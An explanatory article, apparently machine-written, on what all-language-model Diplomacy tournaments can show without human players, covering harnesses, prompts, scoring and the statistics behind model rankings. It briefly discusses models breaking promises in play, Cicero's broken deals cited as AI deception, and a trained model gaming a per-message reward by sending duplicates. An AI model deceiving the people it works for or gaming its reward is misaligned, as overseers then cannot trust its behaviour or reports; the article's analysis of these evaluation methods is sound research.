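# What all-language-model Diplomacy tournaments can claim without human players

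## Diplomacy, language-model players and human calibration

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players in which negotiation matters as much as the moves. Allan B. Calhamer designed it in 1954 and began selling it in 1959. Some researchers and developers now fill all seven seats with large language models and publish the results. The media company Every launched one such project, *AI Diplomacy*, in June 2025, partly to find out which models are trustworthy. Its launch article describes one model as a schemer and another as stubbornly peaceful.

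In a model-only tournament, a language model plays every seat, so it is an open question how much of what the games show would hold with human players. The answer differs from claim to claim, and accusing a model of treachery requires different evidence from ranking models. Most published results also concern 2025 models, which newer ones have since replaced, so the results are now mainly useful as evidence about the method.

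### The rules in brief

The board is a map of Europe before the First World War, divided into 75 provinces. Each player controls one of seven powers: Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. Thirty-four provinces are supply centres, and a power can keep one army or fleet for each centre it holds. Russia starts with four centres and the others with three, which leaves twelve unclaimed. A power wins when it holds 18 centres, a majority, but many games end before that happens. Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the sixth edition of the official rulebook, also allows the surviving players to agree on a shared draw. Alternatively, the group can stop at a fixed turn or hour and give the win to whoever has the most centres.

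A game year has a spring turn and an autumn turn. In each, the players negotiate, write their orders in secret, and then reveal them all at once, so nobody can wait to see whether an ally keeps a promise before committing. After the autumn turn, the players count their centres and add or remove units to match. Chance plays no part apart from the draw for powers at the start.

Every unit receives one of four orders:

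- Hold: the unit stays where it is.
- Move: the unit tries to enter a neighbouring province, which is an attack if another unit is there.
- Support: the unit gives up its own move and lends its strength to another unit that is holding or moving nearby.
- Convoy: a fleet at sea carries an army from one coast to another.

All units are equally strong, so one unit cannot dislodge another without support. That support can come from the player's own units or from another player's, which is why players have so much to discuss.

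### One promise, four outcomes

Suppose Germany has an army in Silesia and wants to push a Russian army out of neighbouring Prussia. England has a fleet in the Baltic Sea, which also borders Prussia, and tells Germany that the fleet will support the attack. Germany orders its army into Prussia, and Russia orders its army to hold. (The position adapts an example from Renegade Game Studios in which Germany also owns the fleet.) Whether the attack succeeds depends on the order England wrote.

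| England's fleet in the Baltic | Strength in Prussia | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the German attack, as promised | Germany 2, Russia 1 | Germany takes Prussia; the Russian army must retreat or disband |
| Holds | Germany 1, Russia 1 | Nothing moves |
| Moves into Berlin, which Germany left empty | Germany 1, Russia 1 | The attack fails and England now sits in a German supply centre |
| Supports as promised, but a Russian fleet attacks it from the Gulf of Bothnia | Germany 1, Russia 1 | The attack fails although England kept its word |

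In the last case, the rules cancel the support because the supporting fleet was attacked. In Prussia itself, Germany sees the same failure as in the two cases above. Anyone checking whether England kept its promise has to read England's orders, because the board position is not enough to tell.

The orders do not show England's motive either. If its fleet merely held, England may have meant to deceive Germany from the start, changed plans after negotiations ended, or written the order incorrectly. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) also points out that some broken commitments in games with human players are honest mistakes.

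Players routinely make offers of this kind. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), a study of detecting deception in Diplomacy, quotes a message in which Austria tells another player "I'll support you into Kiel in exchange for support into Bulgaria", but Austria did not give the support.

### Full press, no press and lying

In full press, players may send messages privately to each other or publicly to the whole table. In public press, every message goes to everyone. In no press, which the online Diplomacy site vDiplomacy calls Gunboat, players may not send messages.

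In no-press Diplomacy, players cannot send messages, but they can still communicate a little through their orders. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes players who propose an alliance by supporting a neighbour's unit unasked, or declare war by massing units on a border. If the rules allow impossible orders, players can use those as signals too. For example, Russia might order an army in St. Petersburg to support an English army from Paris to London. The order has no effect on the board, but Russia may be using it to suggest that France attack England. When a language model does well in full-press games, where players can exchange messages, the result may be due to its moves, its messages or both. Running the model without messages helps to separate these effects.

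Under the Diplomacy rulebook, players "may say anything they wish" during negotiations, and neither spoken nor written deals are binding. One of the rulebook's examples of conflicting moves includes a Russian player who falsely promised to leave Prussia. A lie, meaning a statement the speaker believes false or a promise the speaker does not intend to keep, made to mislead, is therefore a legal play, like a bluff in poker. It is not by itself misconduct, whether by a person or a model, but it can still be a sign of what a system is able to do. *AI Deception* (2023) lists among its examples of deceptive AI the deals that Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy program, broke with human players. Showing misconduct would require something more than the lie, such as an instruction to play honestly that the model disregarded, or a false report to the people running the game.

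### A language model as a player

A language model takes in and produces only text, so it needs software, called a harness, to play Diplomacy. The harness describes the board and messages to the model in text, prompts it for moves and passes them to the game. The model's only information about earlier turns is what that text includes.

The harness in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) gives a fair idea of the work involved. For each unit, it lists the province, its neighbours, the nearest foreign units and the nearest supply centres. It also provides the orders from recent turns, the model's private diary, and the model's rating of each other power on a five-step scale from enemy to ally. In the negotiation phase, the models write their messages simultaneously and the harness delivers them. In the order phase, it lists every legal move and prompts each model to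 choose in standard notation. If an answer makes no sense or doesn't arrive within 30 seconds, the harness prompts the model again. If that also fails, it defaults to silence in negotiation and a hold order on the board.

These are sensible engineering choices, but they affect the results. Even when given the legal moves, the models that Duffy and colleagues tested had between 6 and 14 per cent of their orders rejected as invalid. In the Baltic example, if England is a language model that promised support and then produced a garbled order, the game records a fleet that held, just as it would for a player who had decided to let Germany down. The result of such a game therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and might have been different with another harness.

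The models in these tournaments are general-purpose and have no special training for Diplomacy, whereas many of the programs in earlier Diplomacy research learned from large collections of human games.

### Tying a score to human play

A score from a model-only tournament compares the models in it with one another. Human calibration means linking such a score to human play, through human opponents, records of human games or human judges. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), which predates chatbots, shows why that link needs checking. It describes DORA, a program that learned the game without human examples. When six copies of DORA played against one copy of a rival program, DORA won overwhelmingly. When one copy of DORA played against six copies of a rival, it did slightly worse than earlier programs that had drawn on human games. DORA had apparently become very good at a kind of Diplomacy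 that people do not play. Its rivals were also programs, so the experiment does not measure DORA against people, but it shows that whether a player looks dominant or middling can depend on who controls the other six powers.

The most direct way to calibrate is to put people in some of the seats. This can measure how well an AI player does against them and whether its messages influence them. Wongkamjan and colleagues did this with Cicero, in two dozen games that took more than 200 hours of human play. They also asked the participants to mark which messages they thought were lies and which players they thought were machines. Such tests are scarce because a full game occupies several people for an afternoon, whereas a model-only game can run without them.

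Records of human games are cheaper and serve a different purpose, which is to show what people did in a given position and how often. The 156,468 games that Paquette and colleagues collected provide base rates. For instance, Turkey won outright in 7.2 per cent of them and Italy in 3.6 per cent. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used 1,000 rounds of negotiation from human games to study language. They had a model write a reply in one player's place and compared its tactics, such as apologising, reasoning or building rapport, with those that people had used in the same rounds.

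An archive of human games contains no reactions to the model, so it can't show whether the players would have believed the model's messages. Li and colleagues therefore make no claim about whether a model that negotiates more like a person would win more games. Win rates from an archive need even more care. People playing France won 6.1 per cent of the games in the Paquette archive, while Duffy and colleagues report that Devstral-Small, a small model, won nine games out of ten as France after they rewrote its instructions to favour attack. These figures don't show that the model plays France better than people do, because its opponents were language models.

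Human experts can also judge games they did not play in, and say whether a move is strong, odd or rude by the standards of the hobby. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the expert player Markus Zijlstra, who was involved in Cicero's development, comments on Diplodocus, Meta's program for no-press Diplomacy. It tended to play Germany mainly with fleets, though Germany traditionally relies on armies, and in one game it moved early into an Austrian home centre, which no-press players would often take as an act of war. Such comments compare a program's habits with human custom, but they cannot establish how strong the program is, since an unusual plan may or may not be a good one.

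Human judges can also check labels. Tournaments produce far more messages than anyone wants to read, so researchers often use a model judge, a language model that labels messages or actions in place of a human annotator. Li and colleagues first had three experts label 128 messages by hand. The experts' agreement was 0.678 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. That is respectable, but the experts still quite often saw different tactics in the same message, and a model judge's labels can hardly be more certain than the expert labels they are checked against.

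Any comparison with human players depends on which people are sampled. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) argues that claims of "human-level" performance vary with the test and with the sample of humans behind it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who do the same tasks as the AI system with the same instructions and tools. That sample seems reasonable for general reasoning, but most people in it would probably never have played Diplomacy, and a model could beat them all without being a challenge for a regular club player. The requirement of "the same tools" is also awkward to apply, because the harness gives a model a list of every legal move, which people don't get when they play at a table.

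### The kinds of claim

Accounts of model-only tournaments tend to run several claims together. Six of them need separate treatment.

- Rank among models: one model did better than another in these games, with this harness and this way of scoring. The claim does not mention people, so it can stand or fall without them.
- Level of play: a model plays well, or plays like a novice or an expert. First place does not establish this, because somebody comes first at a table of beginners too.
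- Betrayal: a model deliberately broke an agreement that another player was relying on, for its own gain. What researchers usually count is narrower. It is the promise-breaking rate, the share of a player's identified promises that its next orders do not honour, and it leaves out both intention and gain.
- Style: a model tends to play in a certain way, such as aggressively, deceptively or cooperatively. A description of this sort is a style profile. It is a claim about the model only if the tendency survives a change of instructions, opponents or country.
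- Persuasion: a model's messages changed what another player did or thought. To support it, one needs some idea of what the other player would have done without the messages, and in these tournaments the other player is always a model.
- Play against people: a result from games among models would also hold when the other players are human. The short word for this is transfer. Every's launch article leans on it when it offers the games as help with the question "Can I trust AI?", since the one asking is a person and not a rival model.

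## How model-only tournaments are set up

In December 2024 a hobbyist posted a model-only Diplomacy benchmark on GitHub. It gives each model an Elo rating, which rises with wins and falls with losses, as in chess. The author wanted to test how well models reason with other players, manipulate them and plan ahead, and, more subjectively, how well they lie to each other. The project's description lists "Playing real people" among the things the benchmark leaves out, along with learning from past games and a full view of the board. The author thinks the board view could matter because people may react to how a position looks. Some models might be unable to process the whole history of a game, so the author planned to give them summaries.

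Later projects use more elaborate software but still have no human players. They differ mainly in who controls the other six powers, which changes what a good result means. At a mixed table, several different models play each other. In a fixed-opponent test, the tested model plays one power and copies of a single unchanging model play the other six.

### A mixed table: AI Diplomacy

*AI Diplomacy*, which Every launched in June 2025, has different models play against each other. Its list of 18 models includes OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1, and seven of them play in each game. In every negotiation phase, each model can send up to five messages, either privately or to all players, so it can't write privately to all six opponents. Every ran dozens of games, some of them 36 hours long, and streamed them on Twitch. One of its three stated reasons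 for the project is that the games are fun to watch.

A mixed table resembles an ordinary game of Diplomacy, in which no two players are alike. But a model's result depends on its opponents and its country as well as its own play. Eighteen models can form 31,824 different groups of seven, before anyone assigns the countries. If the organisers ran 36 games, each model would play 14 on average and would get each country about twice. With so few games, a model might do well because it drew a favourable country at a table of weak players.

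### A fixed-opponent test: France against six copies of one model

Duffy and colleagues dealt with this problem by keeping the country and opponents the same. Their benchmark appeared as a preprint in August 2025 and in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference, in March 2026. The tested model always plays France, and six copies of Devstral-Small play the other powers. Devstral-Small, from the French company Mistral, has 24 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which makes it small enough to run on consumer hardware. Each tested model plays 20 games, with three rounds of messages in each negotiation phase, and games stop in 1925 if nobody has won by then.

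In this test, OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 each played 20 games against Devstral-Small but never played each other, so it was not a contest among frontier models, the most advanced ones of their time. The comparison is fair in that both models faced the same task, but the one that did better against Devstral-Small might still lose to the other if they played directly.

Diplomacy results vary a lot from game to game, so keeping the country and the opponents the same makes differences between models easier to see. The tests are also fairly cheap, since six of the seven players are small models. Testing a model cost from $15 for Mistral-Small, which is about the size of Devstral-Small, to $250 for o3. The researchers could also repeat the test with messages switched off, as they did for o3 and Kimi-K2.

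### One turn, step by step

In the harness that Duffy and colleagues built, a turn in which units can move goes like this:

1. The harness takes the position from the game engine, the program that applies the rules, and turns it into text, including routes from the model's units to the nearest foreign units and supply centres.
2. The harness adds the model's diary entries, its labels for the other powers and the earlier orders, along with its current goals and the year in which the game will end.
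3. The models exchange messages in three simultaneous rounds. An answer to an offer can only arrive one round later, so there is time for an offer, a reply and a confirmation, but not for much haggling.
4. Each model writes a private summary of the talks. The prompt asks what it has agreed to, what it means to order and "whether you intend to fulfil" the agreements. The model also updates its goals and its labels for the other powers.
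5. Each model writes out its reasoning, followed by its orders in a fixed format.
6. After any retries and default holds, the engine works out the results for all seven powers.

A mistake in the text would mislead a model much as a misprinted map would mislead a person. The paper's sample description of Venice lists Tyrolia among the nearest supply centres, but Tyrolia is not a supply centre on the standard board. The error may be only in the paper's example.

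Models can lose information between negotiating and writing orders. The summary prompt includes the warning "You will not see the full negotiation log in the order decision phase" and an instruction to pass on whatever is important. The game description template has a slot for the current round's messages, so a model may still see some of them. But if a model makes a promise in one round and leaves it out of its summary, it may break the promise only because the promise is no longer in its prompt. People forget promises too, but in an online game they can scroll back and check.

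The list of possible orders also leaves out support for other powers' units. It covers a power's own moves and the support its units can give each other. Under the instructions, the model has to work out the missing orders from the positions on the board. In the Baltic example, the list would include a hold and a move to Berlin for England's fleet, but not the support that England promised.

The harness does list the foreign units that could support the model's own. A sample for Russia shows that a Turkish fleet in Ankara could support a Russian fleet moving from Sevastopol to Armenia. The model can therefore see which support to request, but it has to work out which support it can give. This makes a promise of support harder to keep than a promise to stay out of a province, and counts of broken promises in these games should allow for that.

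### What the instructions ask for

Each model also receives a system prompt, a set of instructions that applies throughout the game. It sets the goal of world domination through 18 supply centres and gives a few tips, including "Expand aggressively" and "Avoid passive hold moves". The instructions for writing orders repeat this advice and add that holds "tend to be wasted orders".

Duffy and colleagues describe their baseline prompts as minimal and say they chose them to avoid biasing the models' behaviour. These prompts are milder than the later versions but still push all seven players to attack, so the benchmark can't show how aggressive a model would be if it were given only the rules and asked to play.

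Even with such tips, the models often held, and many of the smaller ones gave hold orders more than half the time. The researchers suspected that the models had seen little writing on Diplomacy strategy in training, and they rewrote the prompts three times to make them attack more. The table shows how Mistral-Small's hold orders changed.

| Prompts | Main message | Share of hold orders |
|---|---|---|
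| Baseline | Expand, and avoid holding | 58.9% |
| Version 1 | Support your own attacks first and your allies' moves second | 45.8% |
| Version 2 | Nearly every hold wastes a turn, and even a failed attack forces enemies to defend | 40.8% |
| Version 3 | Holding never wins, and units are "conquistadors, not castle guards" | 24.1% |

The new prompts also affected who won. Playing as France, Devstral-Small won nine of ten games with the version 3 prompts but only three of ten with the baseline prompts, when it captured little more than half as many supply centres. Ten games is a small sample, but a gap this wide would occur only about one time in fifty if the prompts made no difference.

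Version 3 of the prompts is more aggressive in tone, but it also contains more examples of support orders and requires the model to write down how many centres it will capture, with zero not allowed. The comparison of full games doesn't separate these changes, so it is hard to tell which of them improved the results. More attacking play may also have worked because the opponents were passive. A human player who saw France send every unit forward might move into the empty provinces behind them.

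*To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* reports a similar effect with a stronger model in Every's *AI Diplomacy* project, where more aggressive prompting turned GPT-5 "from a patsy into a formidable contender". This is an impression, not a measurement, but it suggests the effect is not confined to small models. A few lines of instructions can make the same model look timid or dangerous, so a result means little without the prompts that produced it.

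### Orders that fail

The invalid-order rates of 6 to 14 per cent mean that a power with ten units has about one order rejected each turn. Duffy and colleagues call these rates quite high but expected them from general-purpose chat models. Most models made more errors as they gained units, so the task became harder for a model that was doing well. The number of errors hardly rose for o3 and its more powerful variant, o3-pro.

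A legal order can still fail. Only about half of the orders to support another unit's move succeeded. In the rest, an attack cut the support or dislodged the supporting unit, or the order had no effect, for example because the other unit did not make the move. A model that gets support wrong half the time will be a poor ally even when it cooperates. Few models other than the large ones used support much.

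The researchers looked for ways to reduce the errors without paying for whole games. Their method, which they call Critical State Analysis, is to save one position and replay a single phase from it 30 to 120 times under different conditions. This uses about one-eightieth of the text that the same number of full games would need. With Devstral-Small playing all seven powers, three changes to the prompt made more orders succeed:

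- repeating the possible moves in a short list;
- explaining support orders, with twelve examples;
- leaving out the orders from earlier turns.

The explanation of support mostly improved ordinary moves and did little for support orders. A model that no longer sees earlier orders may make fewer errors in its own orders but know less about whom to trust, because earlier orders are a player's best evidence of who has kept their word. Replaying one phase measures the first effect but not the second, which would only appear over several turns.

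### Limits that the authors state

Duffy and colleagues acknowledge several of these restrictions. They tested only France, ended the games in 1925 and allowed three rounds of messages to save money and reduce the variation between games. They also note that the main opponents, Devstral-Small and Mistral-Small, may not represent the full range of strategic play.

Duffy and colleagues changed their advice for future work between the two versions of their paper. In the preprint, they recommended that later studies "include human or more diverse AI opponents". In the published version, they recommended only "more diverse opponents". They give no reason, and may just have been saving space, since they shortened the whole sentence. Testing against a wider range of models would show whether a result depends on Devstral-Small, but not how the tested model does against people.

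### Harnesses of 2026

Three of the same researchers took part in a follow-up project that uses the harness to train a model as well as to test one. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the model acts through tools, which are commands it can call when it wants. It can use them to look up the position, list a unit's legal orders, read the rules, send a message, read or write the diary, submit orders and end the phase. The model therefore has to decide what to look at, whereas the earlier harness put everything into one long text. A training game lasts only ten phases, or at most five game years, while the benchmark games can run for 25 game years.

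The model in training was Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B. It played thousands of games, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to repeat whatever had earned more reward than its other attempts from the same starting conditions. It gained one point for each supply centre it captured and lost one for each centre it gave up. It also received a smaller bonus for holding more centres than at the start and 0.02 points for every message it sent in a movement phase, and was penalised for malformed commands.

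The reward for messages led the model, late in training, to send duplicate messages and also to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no points. An observer who saw only the games might have described the model as talkative, without knowing that the researchers had rewarded it for every message.

The model failed to improve in a second training run. Yan and colleagues linked the failure to one command, the tool that ends a phase, which the model learned to use only in the successful run. A model can thus do badly in such a harness for a reason unrelated to negotiation or strategy.

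In another prompt experiment, the team used a Qwen3 model that had not been trained on the game. It played France in ten games with the standard prompt and in ten with added hints on ten kinds of behaviour, such as building coalitions and trading favours. Its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65 with the hints, on a scale that combines survival, supply centres and early victory.

The researchers report this as a statistically significant gain, with a t-value (the difference relative to the scatter in the results) of 2.91. But if the margins they give are standard deviations, that value fits 20 games per condition, not the ten they describe. With ten, it would be about 2.06, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The result agrees with the earlier prompt experiment but adds less support than a t-value of 2.91 would.

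Other model-only arenas use their own games instead of Diplomacy. In *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026), models compete in a winner-take-all game of cooperation, conflict and persuasion. With 999 games and 49 models, it provides a much larger basis for comparing models than a few dozen games among 18. But because the game is different, its results can't show which model is better at Diplomacy.

*Age of LLM* (2026) describes a game for two models on a map that each sees only in part. With only two players, there can be no alliances, which are most of what Diplomacy players negotiate about. The models keep no memory between turns, whereas the Diplomacy harnesses give them a diary. Replays of all 54 completed matches are public, but the game's code is private so that future models can't memorise it in training. Diplomacy lacks this protection because its rules and a good deal of strategy advice have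 been online for years.

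## What a ranking among models shows

A ranking summarises a particular set of games. Duffy and colleagues ranked OpenAI's o3 first because it had the highest average score of twelve models over 20 games as France, against six copies of Devstral-Small, with the baseline prompts and a cutoff at game year 1925. Claude Opus 4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 appear elsewhere in the paper but not among the twelve, so o3's first place doesn't show that it is better than them. A different country, set of opponents, prompt or scoring rule could change the order of the same models.

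Such a claim can do without human players, but it does need a sensible score and enough games.

### How the Game Score works

Wins and draws alone are little help when a game stops at a deadline with several powers still standing. Organisers of human tournaments have the same problem. Arkenstone Publishing's *Overview of the Diplomacy scoring conundrum* lists some questions they face, such as whether a draw among few players is better than a draw among many, and whether a late elimination is better than an early one. The World Diplomacy Database catalogues many of their scoring systems. Some count supply centres, some go by final place, and others reward draws or combine several of these.

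The choice of scoring system can decide which player ranks higher. Suppose one player finishes first on its board with eight centres, and another finishes second on a different board with ten. The player with eight centres ranks higher if the system scores by place, but lower if it counts centres.

Duffy and colleagues combine survival, supply centres and early victory in a single number, the Game Score. With years counted from 1900 and a stop in 1925, the formula is:

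Game Score = Y + C + W × (25 − V)

Y is the year in which the model was eliminated, or 25 if it never was. C is the number of supply centres it held at that point. W is 1 if the model won and 0 if it didn't, and V is the year of the win. Three games would score as follows.

| Game | Survival | Centres | Bonus for winning early | Game Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminated in 1910 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
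| Alive in 1925 with 5 centres | 25 | 5 | 0 | 30 |
| Won in 1918 with 18 centres | 25 | 18 | 7 | 50 |

The winner gets all 25 points for survival, although its game ended in 1918, because no one eliminated it.

In the middle row, survival accounts for 25 of the 30 points. France starts with three centres, so a model that still held only three in 1925 would score 28. The lowest-ranked of the twelve models, Google's gemma-3-12b, averaged 29.4. The survival points don't change the order of models that always last until 1925, but they make the models look more alike. o3's average is 1.4 times that of gemma-3-12b, or 3.7 times after subtracting 25 from both.

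The formula also treats some results differently from the rules. A power that wins in 1925 with 18 centres scores 43, one point more than a power that ends that year with 17. A power that loses its last centre in 1924 scores 24, while one that survives to the end of the game with a single centre scores 26. The formula deducts nothing when another power wins, so a model with five centres gets 30 points whether the game ran out of time or a rival won.

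An average Game Score doesn't show how often a model won. o3 could have averaged 41.2 by ending all 20 games with about 16 centres and no win, or by winning ten games in 1918 and finishing the other ten with seven or eight centres. This doesn't make the Game Score a bad measure, since a scale based only on wins would show very little about the weaker models.

### Which differences are larger than chance

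The preprint lists the average Game Scores next to the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers.

| Model | Game Score | Chatbot Arena rating |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 | 1451 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 | 1420 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 | 1409 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 | 1396 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 | 1330 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 | 1316 |
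| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.4 ± 2.1 | 1397 |
| Command A | 32.8 ± 1.3 | 1345 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 32.3 ± 1.1 | 1319 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 31.6 ± 1.3 | 1329 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 | 1349 |
| gemma-3-12b | 29.4 ± 1.0 | 1340 |

Duffy and colleagues don't define the ± figures. They could be standard deviations (how much single games vary), standard errors (the uncertainty of the average), or 95 per cent margins (about twice the standard error).

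The uncertainty figures in the table are almost certainly 95 per cent margins, because that reading matches another result in the paper. Duffy and colleagues report that o3 finished 0.65 points ahead of Kimi-K2, with a p-value of 0.79, meaning that two equally good models would show a gap at least that large 79 per cent of the time. The p-value would be about 0.55 if the table's figures were standard deviations, 0.89 if they were standard errors and 0.79 if they were 95 per cent margins.

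The margin for the gap between two models is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For o3 and Mistral-Small, that margin is 3.3 points and the gap is 10.1 points, so o3 clearly did better in this test.

The table is good evidence that o3 belongs in the top six, but not that it is the best model among them. None of the fifteen pairs in this group differs by more than its margin. The largest gap, between o3 and Llama-3.3-70B, is 3.1 points, and its margin is 4.0.

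The leading group is clearly separate from the bottom five. Even the closest pair across the two groups, Llama-3.3-70B and Command A, is 5.3 points apart with a margin of 2.8. Qwen3-235B-A22B falls between the groups. Its lead of 2.6 points over Command A only just exceeds the margin of 2.5. That result deserves little weight, because twelve models form 66 pairs, and about three pairs would appear to differ at this level even if all the models were equally good.

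Duffy and colleagues also conclude that larger models play better. The three lowest-ranked models have 12, 24 and about 30 billion parameters. The pattern is less clear higher up, where Llama-3.3, with 70 billion parameters, had a higher average than Qwen3, with 235 billion. That gap is within its margin too, so it doesn't contradict the general trend.

More games would separate the models better, as the researchers suggest, but could be expensive because the strongest models' scores vary a great deal from game to game. Shrinking the margin of error in comparing o3 with Kimi-K2 to 0.6 points, the gap between them in the table, would take roughly 1,300 games for each model. At $250 for 20 games, o3's share alone would cost about $16,000.

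### o3 and Kimi-K2 without messages

Although o3 and Kimi-K2 had nearly the same average score, the other powers rated o3 more warmly, even when it had a large army. Duffy and colleagues suspected that these good relations lowered o3's score by making it reluctant to take territory from its allies. They repeated the benchmark for both models in no-press games, and o3 finished 3.1 points ahead (p = 0.021).

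The no-press result is fairly good evidence that o3 chooses better moves than Kimi-K2 against silent copies of Devstral-Small. It is much weaker evidence that messages eliminated o3's lead. With messages, the 95 per cent range puts o3 anywhere from about 4 points behind Kimi-K2 to more than 5 points ahead. That range includes the no-press gap of 3.1 points, so o3's real advantage may have been the same in both tests. The gap differed by 2.45 points between the two tests, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points.

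If messages do narrow the gap, o3's loyalty to its allies is only one possible reason, because switching off messages stops all seven players from communicating. Kimi-K2 might benefit more from messages than o3 does, or the copies of Devstral-Small might defend themselves differently when they can coordinate. The paper reports the gap without messages but not the two scores used to calculate it, so it is unclear whether o3 scored higher without messages or Kimi-K2 scored lower.

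### Agreement with Chatbot Arena

Duffy and colleagues also support their ranking by pointing out that it resembles the one on Chatbot Arena. *What is LMArena actually measuring*, which uses the site's newer name, explains that a user writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into Elo ratings.

The correlation between the two columns of the table is 0.651, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. Two unrelated sets of scores for twelve models would show a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in 45. But with so few models the estimate is rough. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.12 to 0.89, so the true relation could be anything from barely noticeable to very strong.

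The top four models, which are high in both columns, also account for most of the correlation. Among the remaining eight, the correlation is −0.06. Eight models with similar Arena ratings are too few to rule out a relation, but the preprint's claim that models with higher Arena scores "consistently achieve better Diplomacy scores" is too strong. Llama-3.3-70B has the lowest Arena rating of the twelve but came sixth at Diplomacy, ahead of the higher-rated Mistral-Small, which came eleventh.

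The agreement makes it less likely that the Diplomacy ranking is just noise or an oddity of the harness. It suggests that whatever makes a model generally capable also helps it play Diplomacy. This is plausible because a player has to follow long instructions and keep track of a complicated position.

Comparing the Diplomacy scores with Arena ratings doesn't calibrate them to human play, even though the Arena votes come from people. The voters judged answers to their own questions and weren't negotiating with a model that was competing for their supply centres. A high Arena rating therefore can't show how well a model would do against human players, or whether they would believe its promises. No outside comparison can settle the order of the top six models either, because their Game Scores are too close together.

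### When the opponents change

More games would reduce the uncertainty, but they would all be against Devstral-Small. An invented example shows why that matters. Model A attacks with all its units and leaves its home centres empty, while model B expands slowly and keeps some units at home. Both play France, first against passive opponents that mostly hold, and then against wary ones that move into any unguarded centre. A could rank above B against the passive opponents and below it against the wary ones.

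| Opponents | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Wins in 1915: 25 + 18 + 10 = 53 | Alive in 1925 with 10 centres: 35 | A |
| Wary | Eliminated in 1908: 8 | Alive in 1925 with 7 centres: 32 | B |

The models play the same way throughout, and each ranking is correct for the opponents it used. A benchmark with only passive opponents would rank A first no matter how many games it included.

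In a tournament with both kinds of opponent, the ranking of A and B depends on the mix of opponents. A has the higher average only if more than four in seven of its games are against passive opponents. An organiser who added several new versions of one passive model could therefore move A to the top unintentionally. *Reevaluating Openended Evaluation of Large Language Models* proposes a rating method that prevents this, because adding near-copies of an existing entry doesn't change the ratings. The method still can't show how A would perform against a type of opponent missing from the tournament.

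The ranking also depends on the scoring rule. If the organiser counted only wins in the same games, A would lead against passive opponents and tie with B against wary ones, where neither model wins, so B would never rank above A.

Duffy and colleagues describe a game that may show a similar effect between real models. Kimi-K2 did almost as well as o3 against Devstral-Small. But in a game where the two met, with o3 as Russia and Kimi-K2 as Turkey, Kimi-K2 agreed to give up Constantinople although it could have defended the city, and o3 eliminated Kimi-K2 by the end of 1905. One game in which the models played different countries can't establish that o3 is stronger.

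Human players might resemble the passive opponents, the wary ones or neither. A ranking from games among models can't show which, so a model correctly ranked first in those games may not be the best at playing with people.

### Two other Diplomacy rankings

Some rankings are published with so little information that it is hard to tell what they measure. Codesota's *Diplomacy Arena*, a table on a website that collects benchmark results, gives percentages for 15 models. Gemini-3-Pro is first with 60 per cent, followed by o3 and Grok-4-Fast with 58, and Opus-4.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash with 57. AFM-4.5B is last with 31. The table does not define the score or give the number of games or a margin of error.

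The percentages are probably not shares of games won at a mixed table, because the 15 figures average 49.5 per cent. With seven players and at most one winner per game, the average win rate could not exceed about 14 per cent if all the models played equally often. A score that counts how often a model finishes ahead of another model would fit, since such scores average 50 per cent, but so would several other kinds of score.

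If the percentages are simple shares of wins or better finishes, each model would need around 2,000 independent games for the three-point gap between Gemini-3-Pro and Opus-4.5 to exceed the margin of error. Codesota also keeps only the best public result for each model, which favours models with more published attempts because each attempt is another chance of a lucky score. Codesota's *RL Environments* (June 2026), an index of such benchmarks, doesn't include Diplomacy Arena.

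The table agrees quite well with the results against Devstral-Small. The five models that appear in both are in the same order, except that Kimi-K2 and Gemini-2.5-Flash swap places. Two random orders of five models would match at least that closely about one time in 24. This agreement would be useful support for the ranking if the two sets of games were independent, but the table doesn't show whether they used different harnesses or opponents. Diplomacy Arena is therefore a reason to look for the underlying games, but it gives little reason to believe that Gemini-3-Pro is the best Diplomacy player of the 15.

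Softmax's *Cogplomacy*, a newer Diplomacy league, is much clearer about its method. Anthropic's Claude controls all seven powers, and the competitors differ only in the prompts their owners wrote. Before each movement phase, every power writes one public message and up to six private letters. The league assigns countries by a random seed and hides the competitors' names, so players can't recognise allies from earlier games.

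In October 2026 the ratings of the seven competitors ranged from 850 to 1158. If these ratings work like Elo ratings in chess, the top competitor would do better than the bottom one about 85 per cent of the time. Some of that spread may be luck, and the league's standings don't include margins of error. None of it can come from differences between models, because every competitor uses Claude. In a tournament where each model has its own prompt, differences between the prompts could therefore explain part of a gap this size.

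Cogplomacy also scores games differently. If nobody has won when the turns run out, each power's score is its share of the supply centres, so a power with one centre left gets only 3 per cent and an eliminated power gets nothing. Under the Game Score in Duffy and colleagues' benchmark, surviving to 1925 with one centre earns 16 points more than being eliminated in 1910, which is a larger gap than the one between the benchmark's first and last models. A cautious model would therefore look better in that benchmark than in Cogplomacy.

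### Rankings from other games

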